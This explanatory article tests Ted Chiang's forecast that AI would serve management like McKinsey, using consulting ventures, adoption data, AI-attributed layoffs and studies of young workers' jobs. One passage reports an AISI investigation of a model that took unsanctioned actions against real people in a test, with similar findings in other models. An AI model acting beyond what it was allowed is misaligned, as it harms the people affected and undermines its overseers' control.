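# Ted Chiang's 2023 forecast that AI would become "the new McKinsey", checked against events to 2026

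## What did Chiang predict, and which parts can be tested?

Ted Chiang is an American science fiction writer whose novella "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*. He also writes essays on AI for *The New Yorker*. In one of them, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" (May 2023), he argued that AI would work much like a management consultancy, in that owners and managers would use it to cut labor costs and the gains would go to shareholders. The following description of the essay is based on Chiang's interviews and on commentary by other writers.

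McKinsey & Company is probably the best known of the management consultancies, which advise executives on strategy, organization and costs. The employees whose jobs the advice concerns have no consultant of their own. According to NAB Amplify, the online magazine of the US broadcasters' trade association, Chiang chose the comparison because he thinks McKinsey and its rivals helped to destroy the American middle class by making mass layoffs a normal way to raise share prices and executive pay. The newsletter Reality Studies points out that consultants and AI can both help executives avoid accountability. An executive who wants to close a department can commission a study and then present the closure as the consultants' recommendation. Chiang argues that software can serve the same purpose, because a company can say that it only did what "the algorithm" told it to do, even though the company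 ordered the algorithm.

### The argument before and after the essay

Chiang had made the core of this argument two years earlier. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* recounts that in March 2021 Ezra Klein, who hosts an interview podcast for *The New York Times*, asked him whether people should fear superintelligent AI. Chiang replied that fears of AI, like most fears of technology, are really fears of what capitalism will do with it. In the transcript excerpt in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, he then asks Klein to imagine a world run roughly like Denmark, with universal health care, child care, and perhaps free college and a basic income. He says people there would worry far less about a new technology, since Americans mostly worry that companies will use it to cut costs by laying people off. He therefore attributed the harm to economic rules, which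 implies that the same software might do little damage under different rules.

Chiang kept returning to this theme after the essay. In November 2023 he told a Seattle audience that he feared people would use AI to control other people, GeekWire reported. In January 2025, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), he said his view of technology had grown more negative, mainly because he had come to see how often people use it to accumulate wealth. He said he would be much more optimistic if society could stop technology from making a few people extremely rich. That August, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities, Princeton, 2025), he called AI a powerful tool for turning the whole world into "a widget factory", but allowed that humanities scholars might take it over and find other uses for it.

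Chiang's most recent statement comes from a conversation with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, which she published on October 30, 2026. He returned to a question from his 2023 essay, whether AI can do anything besides sharpen "the knife blade of capitalism", and his view had not softened. He said it is easy to see how AI helps capital (those who earn income by owning businesses and assets) against labor (those who earn it by working), but "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital." He also finds it useful to think of AI as a political project that moves authority from individuals to centralized powers, a framing he takes from a 2024 essay by Ali Alkhatib. He observed that AI's promoters like to call it a tool like a hammer while promising that it will transform society in ways no hammer has.

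### AI with goals of its own

Chiang meant the McKinsey comparison to replace the scenario in which an AI acquires its own aims and stops people from switching it off. In one thought experiment, such a machine turns the entire planet into paper clips. In Chiang's version of doomsday, as NAB Amplify reports it, corporations take the machine's place, wrecking the environment and the working class for shareholder value. He had explored the idea in a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, where, according to Salon (2017), he wrote that Silicon Valley capitalists, in imagining superintelligent AI, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

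Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) argued that a likeness of this kind doesn't show whether the machine will arrive. It compared the argument to noting that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concluding that nobody will ever build one. The reply seems right, but Chiang has other grounds for doubt. In March 2021, the month of the Klein interview, he published a *New Yorker* essay against the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves (both are listed in Locus' *Blinks*, 2021). He told Time in 2023 that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss this as a real prospect. He also told Crockett that AI systems have no preferences and will have none for the foreseeable future.

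He is equally skeptical of "the alignment problem", the task of making AI do what people intend. He asked Crockett whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that did exactly as it was told. He added that ExxonMobil would not buy an AI that ignored its instructions and did what was best for the world.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, AISI, 2026) counts against his doubts. It describes a model that took unsanctioned actions against real people during a test, though without real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models. Whatever one thinks about machines having goals, it is no longer safe to assume that an AI will do only what its owner wants.

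### Automation, augmentation and the labor share

The economic forecast depends on the distinction between automation and augmentation, which Erik Brynjolfsson set out in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Automation means using a machine to do a task in place of a person, while augmentation means using one to help a person do a task better or faster. In Brynjolfsson's example, Jeff Bezos could have replaced the cashiers in existing bookstores with robots, which would have saved a little money and left the stores otherwise unchanged. Amazon instead combined people and machines to offer a vastly larger selection, customer reviews, and ordering from home at any hour, which no bookstore could do.

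Automation and augmentation both raise labor productivity, or output per hour worked, but they differ in who can claim the extra output. When a machine can replace workers, the firm depends less on each of them, and bargaining power shifts to the machine's owner. When the machine makes workers more capable, the firm still needs them, so they can demand a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered more over most of the past two centuries, a period in which median wages rose more than tenfold. But he thinks businesses now have too strong an incentive to automate. Labor is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on income from work and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

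The labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, is the usual measure of how income is divided between workers and owners. It can fall while pay rises. For example, if workers get 60 out of a national income of 100, and income then grows by 10 percent and pay by 4 percent, workers get 62.4 out of 110. The labor share has dropped from 60 percent to just under 57 percent. Workers are better off, but owners have taken most of the gain. Chiang's claims about profits and about living standards therefore need separate tests.

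### Five claims and what would test them

A good deal of the essay is moral and political argument, and no statistic will settle it. Chiang asks what progress means if people who work do not get better lives from it, and he wants technologists to question the belief that more technology is always better. The forecast inside that argument comes down to five claims, in paraphrases that are in places sharper than Chiang's own words:

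1. Companies will sell AI mainly to management, and workers will get no equivalent.
2. AI will replace workers.
3. AI will let managers escape blame for job cuts.
4. AI will lower labor costs and raise profits.
5. Without redistributive policy, ordinary living standards will not rise along with AI.

Claim 1 is the one Chiang repeated to Anders in 2026, and he explains the mechanism in his ExxonMobil argument: developers build what corporations will pay for. Evidence for the claim would include sales pitches that promise smaller payrolls, revenue that comes mostly from employers, and AI companies setting up consulting businesses for executives. But employers buy most workplace software, so their buying AI is weak evidence. The second half of the claim is more revealing. Popular products that help employees check a contract, prepare a pay claim, organize a union or leave to start a rival firm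 would be strong evidence against it. A chatbot that makes someone faster at their job would be weaker evidence, because the employer may keep the gains.

The second claim comes from Chiang's description, in NAB Amplify, of AI as a cheap replacement for human workers. The best evidence for it would be a fall in employment or hiring in occupations with high AI exposure (a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up), compared with similar workers in less exposed ones. Steady or growing employment in the exposed occupations would count against it. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the labor economist David Autor argues that AI could give more workers enough support to make high-stakes decisions, in medicine for example, that only elite experts make today. If he is right, people without elite credentials should be moving into better-paid work, which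 would also count against Chiang's claim.

Replacing a task is also different from replacing a job. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors examined 950 occupations in 2018 and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI can do far more now, but this difference still makes its effect on jobs hard to measure. A tool that makes one translator more productive may leave another without work if customers don't want more translation. But when jet engines made pilots more productive, demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

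Chiang's remark about "the algorithm" concerns corporate responsibility in general, and claim 3 applies it to layoffs, which he discusses in connection with McKinsey. Others had the same worry at the time. Eric Heisserer, who wrote the screenplay for *Arrival* and sat on the Writers Guild's negotiating committee during the 2023 strike, said that the writers had feared an over-enthusiastic MBA who would "use AI as an excuse", according to GeekWire (2023). AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons, would support the claim, but only if it helps companies escape blame. It would count against the claim if investors, employees and the press see through the explanation, or if companies avoid mentioning AI because it makes them look bad.

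Chiang told Klein in 2021 that corporations would see new technology as a way to increase profits by reducing costs. In the essay, as quoted by Time, he complains that the money saved goes only "into shareholders' bank accounts". If that is correct, companies that adopt AI should spend less of their revenue on pay and keep more of it as profit than companies that don't, and the labor share across the economy should fall faster than it did before. But competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, employees may win part of them in higher pay, or spending on AI may use them up.

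The last claim follows from the Danish thought experiment. Chiang also said in October 2023, GeekWire reported, that wealth inequality is a problem of political will and has no technological solution. According to NAB Amplify, he wrote in the essay that AI was concentrating wealth so severely that only government could prevent collapse. If AI raised productivity for years while governments did little to redistribute, stagnant real pay for the typical worker would support him, and broad gains in real pay would be strong evidence against him. Comparing countries with generous and thin safety nets might also help, since he expects their outcomes to differ.

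### Why the forecast is hard to score

Chiang's essay attached no dates, magnitudes or probabilities to its predictions. Read literally, "AI will replace workers" is already true, because some copywriters have lost contracts to chatbots, but as a claim about the whole labor market it might remain unproven for decades. Because he set no deadline, a prediction that had not come true by December 2026 is not strictly refuted. The evidence can still show whether events have moved in the direction he expected, and how far.

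Claim 5 is also hard to test because it is conditional. If governments redistribute and living standards rise, the claim will not have been tested. Chiang has also said that government will have to step in, so his view is consistent with either a large new welfare program or none.

Some of what he describes was under way before generative AI existed. Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that the labor share was declining and that the average real wages of Americans with only a high school education had fallen over forty years. He thought changes in the use of technology were the largest single cause, but those were earlier technologies. So if the labor share keeps falling at its old pace, that is not evidence about AI.

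Even a sharp break in a trend would not show what caused it. A labor economist told Platformer, a technology newsletter, in 2026 that it is very hard to attribute job losses to technology even after the fact, partly because firms take a long time to adjust to a new tool. Forecasts disagree for related reasons. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists several unknowns, including how quickly AI improves and spreads through the economy, how well it can substitute for people, and what it costs.

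Claims 2 and 3 also rely on the same evidence: AI-attributed layoffs, meaning announced job cuts for which the employer itself names AI as a reason. Each cut supports only one of the claims. It shows AI replacing workers if the employer is telling the truth, or an employer dodging blame if it is AI washing. A tally of such announcements can't distinguish between these cases.

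## Has AI been sold to management rather than to workers?

In 2026, three years after Chiang compared AI to McKinsey, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each set up a consulting business for corporate clients. McKinsey invested in OpenAI's.

### AI companies become consultants

OpenAI began by recruiting the existing consultancies. On February 23, 2026, it announced multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini to help sell and install Frontier, its platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) calls these agents "AI coworkers" and gives the example of one that handles a customer's problem from start to finish, looking up the record, checking company policy, filing the update and passing on only the cases that need a person. According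 to Kahn's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (2026), McKinsey and BCG help executives decide where to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini focus more on connecting them to a client's existing software. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told CNBC that the consultancies already had deep relationships with the businesses OpenAI needed to reach, TechInformed reported.

In May OpenAI entered the business itself by starting the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion and 19 partner firms, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI (2026) lists McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini among the investors. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, to have staff from the first day. In July it moved to buy a second firm, Northslope.

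OpenAI gave the investors unusual terms, which it left out of its announcement. It guaranteed them a minimum return of 17.5 percent and capped their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) adds that they can leave with that gain after five years. If 17.5 percent is the total over five years, that is only about 3.3 percent a year. If it is an annual rate, they would more than double their money. Either way, OpenAI has taken on part of the investors' risk, presumably because they control so many of the customers it wants.

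Anthropic had announced its own venture a week earlier, backed by $1.5 billion. The founding partners were the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, and Anthropic is a minority shareholder. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each pledged about $300 million. The venture was named Ode in July and had a team of about 160 by August. It sells mainly to mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the engineers to do this work themselves.

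### What a client buys

Both ventures work in much the same way. A few engineers work inside the client's organization and look for where AI could make the most difference. With the client's leaders and operating teams, they pick a few workflows, such as the steps for approving a loan, and rebuild each one around an AI model. They connect the model to the client's data and software, set controls on what it may do, test the result and put it into daily use. Because the models keep improving, the engineers design these systems so that they can change later.

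The Spanish bank BBVA, a partner in OpenAI's venture, had spent months building a tool to analyze credit risk before an OpenAI engineer joined the project. The engineer added a group of agents solely to check the other agents' output, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. Zhao Ying reported this on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adding that OpenAI typically places one to five engineers with a client for a few months to several years.

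Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software.

Private equity firms have a further reason to want AI to cut costs. They buy companies, try to make them more profitable and sell them, usually within several years, so a cost saving raises both the company's profit while they own it and the price they get when they sell. If a company sells for ten times its annual profit, cutting $1 million from its yearly costs adds about $10 million to the price. BCG (2025) told private equity owners that AI could improve the profit margins of the companies they hold. Lichtenberg cites a finding that 85 percent of buyers now consider AI in a company's finance department when deciding what the company is worth.

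Private equity firms also have a defensive motive for partnering with AI companies. AI threatens the value of many software companies they own, and many of the other companies they own don't know how to use it, according to Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026). For the AI companies, these firms are both investors and a sales channel. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

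By November 2026 Ode was trying to get clients to pay for results, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. If a contract counts lower operating costs as a result, Ode will have a direct interest in the client spending less on staff.

### What the sellers promise

Neither company advertises layoffs. OpenAI says successful deployment is about "empowering people and teams to do more." Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) uses as its main example a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to documentation, billing codes and insurance approvals. Engineers would work with the clinicians to build tools that give them more time with patients. The Goldman Sachs executive quoted by Blackstone (2026) talks about helping companies "grow and scale their operations."

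None of these three announcements mentions headcount, an omission that the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a watchdog group, also noticed. Its *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026) counts 71 large private equity-owned American companies that together employ almost 2 million people, and warns that the deals could speed up job cuts there. The group published this within days of the launches, when the ventures had hardly started, so its warning is based on what private equity firms have done after past takeovers.

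The pitches don't promise smaller payrolls, which would have been the clearest support for Chiang's forecast, but the tools they describe could still automate some workers' tasks. The medical tools augment doctors by saving them an hour. In many practices, though, clerical staff handle billing codes and insurance approvals, and the same tools could automate that work. OpenAI's customer-service agent is closer to automation, since a person sees only the cases it can't finish.

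The sellers are open about selling to management. Ode's chief executive says in the launch statement from Hellman & Friedman (2026) that its teams "partner closely with CEOs". Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, quotes him as saying that CEOs have "a long tail of AI engineering needs". Both companies say they also work with frontline staff, and Anthropic's example depends on what clinicians know about their own shifts. But the client's management hires the engineers and has the final say over what they build.

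Managers and employees also expect different things from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average the executives, who approve AI purchases, predicted that AI would cut employment at their own firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent. Both predicted changes are small.

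### McKinsey as a customer

McKinsey has adopted AI itself. Angelo's *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the firm had 40,000 employees and about 20,000 AI agents supporting its work, up from 3,000 agents a year and a half earlier. Bob Sternfels, who runs the firm, has said that it can now grow without adding staff overall. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that the number of people working with clients rose by a quarter while internal support roles fell by a quarter, and the support functions became 10 percent more productive. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Bosses Plot Thousands of Job Cuts With Fees Under Fire* (2025) had described plans to cut about 10 percent of staff in departments that don't serve clients.

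This is close to what Chiang expected companies to do, though AI does not explain all of it. McKinsey grew from 34,000 people in 2020 to about 45,100 at the end of 2023. By May 2025 it was back to about 40,000 (Fortune, 2025). A firm that hired that fast might have shrunk even without AI.

McKinsey's stake in OpenAI's venture is harder to interpret. Axios's generous reading is that the consultancies will learn what OpenAI is planning and pass it on to clients, and its cynical reading is that they are paying for their own replacement. If the cynical reading is right, Chiang's forecast would come true partly through AI taking McKinsey's business.

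The firm also publishes research on the changes it helps clients make. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that roughly 11 million workers may have to move to new jobs. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce. A firm that sells this transformation has an interest in calling it manageable, so the estimate of how many workers may have to move is probably more telling than the forecast of job creation.

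### Who uses AI at work, and how

Consulting ventures are a small part of the market, and broader figures give a more mixed answer. The best public source on American businesses is a Census Bureau survey, sent to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the round covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent said they had, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms with 250 or more employees had a much higher rate, averaging 40.7 percent over six survey rounds, according to Willison's chart of the October 22 release in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

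Census Bureau figures on AI use from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The Bureau had asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and the measured rate jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

Other counts are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That series appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but the executives who use it average only 1.5 hours a week. A firm counts as an adopter in these surveys whether it has reorganized a department around AI or has one person drafting emails with a chatbot.

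Who decided to use the AI matters more for Chiang's claim. A survey of firms can't show that, but comparing it with a survey of individuals gives a hint. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI. Part of the difference is firm size, since one large adopter employs many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, which leaves a gap of about nine points. Differences in the survey questions could explain that gap, but part of it probably comes from employees who started using chatbots before their employers did.

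OpenAI's revenue also came mostly from customers other than employers, although the employers' share is growing. Its finance chief said in January 2026 that business customers brought in roughly 40 percent of revenue and that she expected the share to approach 50 percent by the end of the year, TechInformed reported.

There is less evidence on automation and augmentation. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude use into automation, where someone hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where a person and the model work on it together. In its September 2025 edition, automation accounted for 77 percent of use through the programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, and about half of the conversations in the Claude app. Some difference is unsurprising, because companies often use the interface for software that runs unattended. The index covers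 one company's models, and handing over a task doesn't mean anybody lost a job. Models have also become much better at working alone since September 2025.

In the Census data, by contrast, 66 percent of the firms that use AI say it augments workers' tasks, according to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary from The Culled Criterion. The two figures are compatible because the index counts uses and the survey counts firms. A firm where fifty people draft documents with AI and one automated system answers thousands of customers could truthfully report augmentation even if most of its AI use was automation.

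### Is there a counterpart for workers?

More than a billion people use chatbots directly, many of them for their own purposes. An employee can ask one to explain a non-compete clause, work out unpaid overtime or draft a grievance, which once meant finding a lawyer or a union official. The employer can use the same chatbot to reply, but it usually had a lawyer already. Cheap advice is most valuable to people who had none before, and this seems the best answer to Chiang's remark in October 2026 that it is very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital. But this is an argument about what chatbots make possible, and adoption surveys don't measure how often employees use them this way or whether they win more disputes when they do.

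Unions have also limited what employers may do with AI. Under the contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, studios may not require writers to use AI or treat AI output as source material, a practice that could have lowered writers' credit and pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract is a real gain for labor, but it came from the strike rather than from AI. This fits Chiang's view that rules determine whom a technology benefits.

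Neither of these matches what Ode sells, which is a team of engineers who study a company's operations for months and build systems on its private data. A union could in principle hire such a team to analyze an employer's accounts before pay talks, or to check the employer's scheduling software for contract violations, but it would have to pay for the engineers out of its members' dues. Blackstone invests in Ode because higher profits raise the value of the companies it owns, and no investor earns a comparable return when a union wins a raise. Chiang was right about the consulting business, where the money has gone into services for management, but wrong if he meant that workers would get nothing useful from AI, since they have the same chatbots as their managers.

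## Has AI cost workers their jobs?

US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,836 in all of 2025. But most workers were unusually likely to keep their jobs. By early December, new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000 a week, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The clearest sign of harm is among young people trying to get hired, who aren't included in layoff counts.

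### How the layoffs add up

The best-known figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labor departments and should be treated with caution. A company may announce cuts years in advance, or never make them.

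Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). AI has little to do with that drop. Roughly three-fifths of it came from government, where announced cuts fell from about 308,000 to 23,794 after the very large federal staff reductions of 2025. Technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than the year before.

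AI was a stated reason for 20,992 job cuts in November, or 28 percent of that month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). It was a stated reason for 142,393 cuts so far this year, about 21 percent of all those announced, and for 214,218 since 2023. These figures, which come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, agree with the firm's earlier *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), which gives 71,825 up to the end of 2025. Adding this year's cuts to that number produces 214,218.

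*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's own count of job cuts attributed to AI reached 208,000 for May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total is larger, but it includes November. Without that month, it is 193,226, about 15,000 below Goldman's. The two counts nearly agree for some months. Puresource News gives Goldman's figure for April 2026 as 21,900, while Outlook Business reports that AI accounted for 26 percent of the 83,387 cuts Challenger counted that month, or about 21,700. In October both had roughly 1,200. The difference must come from other months, most likely because the firms treat doubtful cases differently. Challenger put 20,219 cuts from 2025 into a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and Goldman may have counted some of them as AI.

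Both totals are small for an economy the size of America's. If Challenger's count also starts in May 2023, it covers 43 months and averages about 5,000 cuts a month. New benefit claims, at 181,000 a week, come to about 780,000 a month, so the AI cuts equal less than 1 percent of them. The higher 2026 average of about 13,000 cuts a month is still under 2 percent. The real share of layoffs is probably even lower, because many people who lose a job never claim benefits. But neither Challenger nor Goldman can count companies that use AI to shrink their staff without announcing it.

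The monthly figures also depend heavily on a few large announcements. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, though AI had not become less capable in between. Procter & Gamble may account for most of the November jump. The Cincinnati consumer goods company plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and cites AI as one reason. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If nearly all of those are Procter & Gamble's, its four-year plan accounted for up to three quarters of the cuts blamed on AI that month.

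### Is AI the real reason?

Chiang worried that managers would use software as an excuse for their own decisions. An excuse for layoffs works only if other people accept it, and several companies have had trouble getting theirs accepted.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that after a month in use, its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, handling routine questions about refunds and payments. In 2025, its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people again. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) lists Klarna with 700 jobs and a "reversal in 2025", but the 700 was the company's estimate of the assistant's workload, not the number of people it had dismissed.

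When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, it discussed how fast AI was changing business. But days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason for the cuts was the company's culture and not, at least for the moment, AI.

No one can check P&G's explanation yet, because it depends on what AI and factory automation will be able to do by 2030. The insurer Allstate, which also cited AI in November, has a more plausible case, because insurance involves a lot of reading documents and answering customers, which current models do well.

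Some job cuts fit neither explanation. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing the workers, the money for their jobs is going to AI. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centers is telling the truth when it cites AI as a reason, even though AI hasn't taken over the work.

A Goldman study from late 2025 supports this suspicion about money. The study compared layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. According to Fortune (2025), investors had long rewarded layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring, but this time the shares fell. Shares fell by an average of about 2 percent after cuts that companies presented as automation or restructuring, and by more when they used the word "restructuring", according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds 'AI' Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock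 Declines*. The companies making the cuts had weaker profit growth than their peers, and their capital spending, debt and interest costs were growing faster.

This is fairly good evidence that AI washing happens and that it doesn't fool investors. An executive may do slightly better by talking about automation than about restructuring, but neither word protects the share price. Labor economists are skeptical too. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini of Lightcast, which analyzes labor market data, said she did not see AI replacing workers en masse in that data. The opinions of employees and voters are harder to measure, but they matter as much to Chiang's argument as those of investors.

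Goldman asked its bankers in October 2025 how their corporate clients were using AI. Fortune (2025) reported that only 11 percent of the clients were cutting staff because of it, although the figure was 31 percent in technology, media and communications. Forty-seven percent of the bankers said their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, and about a fifth said mainly to cut costs. Challenger describes a large company where AI now answers employees' questions about the handbook and their benefits, which gives human resources staff more time to talk with people about their careers.

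The survey is a year old, and AI can do much more work alone now. It also asked about cutting employees, but a company can also shrink by leaving jobs unfilled. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman found that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had reduced job openings by 12 percent over a year, compared with 8 percent for all companies. Goldman saw managers becoming reluctant to hire while they waited to see how much more productive AI would make their existing staff. A company that shrinks this way has no layoffs to announce, so its managers don't need an excuse. Chiang's McKinsey comparison fits this case badly because it involves consultants recommending mass layoffs.

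### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), examines the people a hiring freeze would hurt. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that appeared every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

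Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 percent. The authors conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

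Companies produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. But the paper also cites a study of California that found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so reduced hiring may not explain the whole gap.

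The declines are also concentrated where Chiang would expect them. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" uses Anthropic's Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation from those where they mostly use it for augmentation. Employment of young workers fell in the automation group. In the augmentation group, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that language models have learned the textbook and manual knowledge that beginners mostly have, but less of what people learn over many years on the job, because it is harder to find in writing.

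Whether AI caused the gap is less certain, as *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, while other critics blamed technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Neither explanation fits the evidence well. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

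Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In a version of the analysis that uses firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change that figure, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts it to 9 points. Adjusting for all three of education, interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

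Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations happen to employ many of them. Or AI may have weakened that demand, since it is best at imitating what formal education teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the second explanation. But employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. AI is probably responsible for some, but not all, of the 19 percent.

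SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Goldman concluded in August 2026 that its American findings hold globally, and that AI hurts people just starting their careers more than other workers, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*.

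The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations, about their use of chatbots in late 2023 and 2024. It linked the answers to official employment records to compare changes in earnings and hours between people who used chatbots and people who didn't, and made the same comparison between workplaces.

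The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Most Danish employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that they were more productive, but employers rearranged tasks instead of cutting hours. They also gave some people new work, such as checking what the AI produced. Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, though Humlum and Vestergaard say there were too few of them to change average earnings.

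The Danish study's results stop around the end of 2024, which is a large limitation because AI agents that can finish a day's work alone came later, as did much of the widening in the American gap. In 2021, Chiang cited Denmark as a place where people would have less to fear from new technology. The study doesn't confirm that Danish rules protected anyone, however, because total employment in exposed occupations also held up in the United States.

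### Low hiring and low unemployment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Lichtenberg reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects it to last another year.

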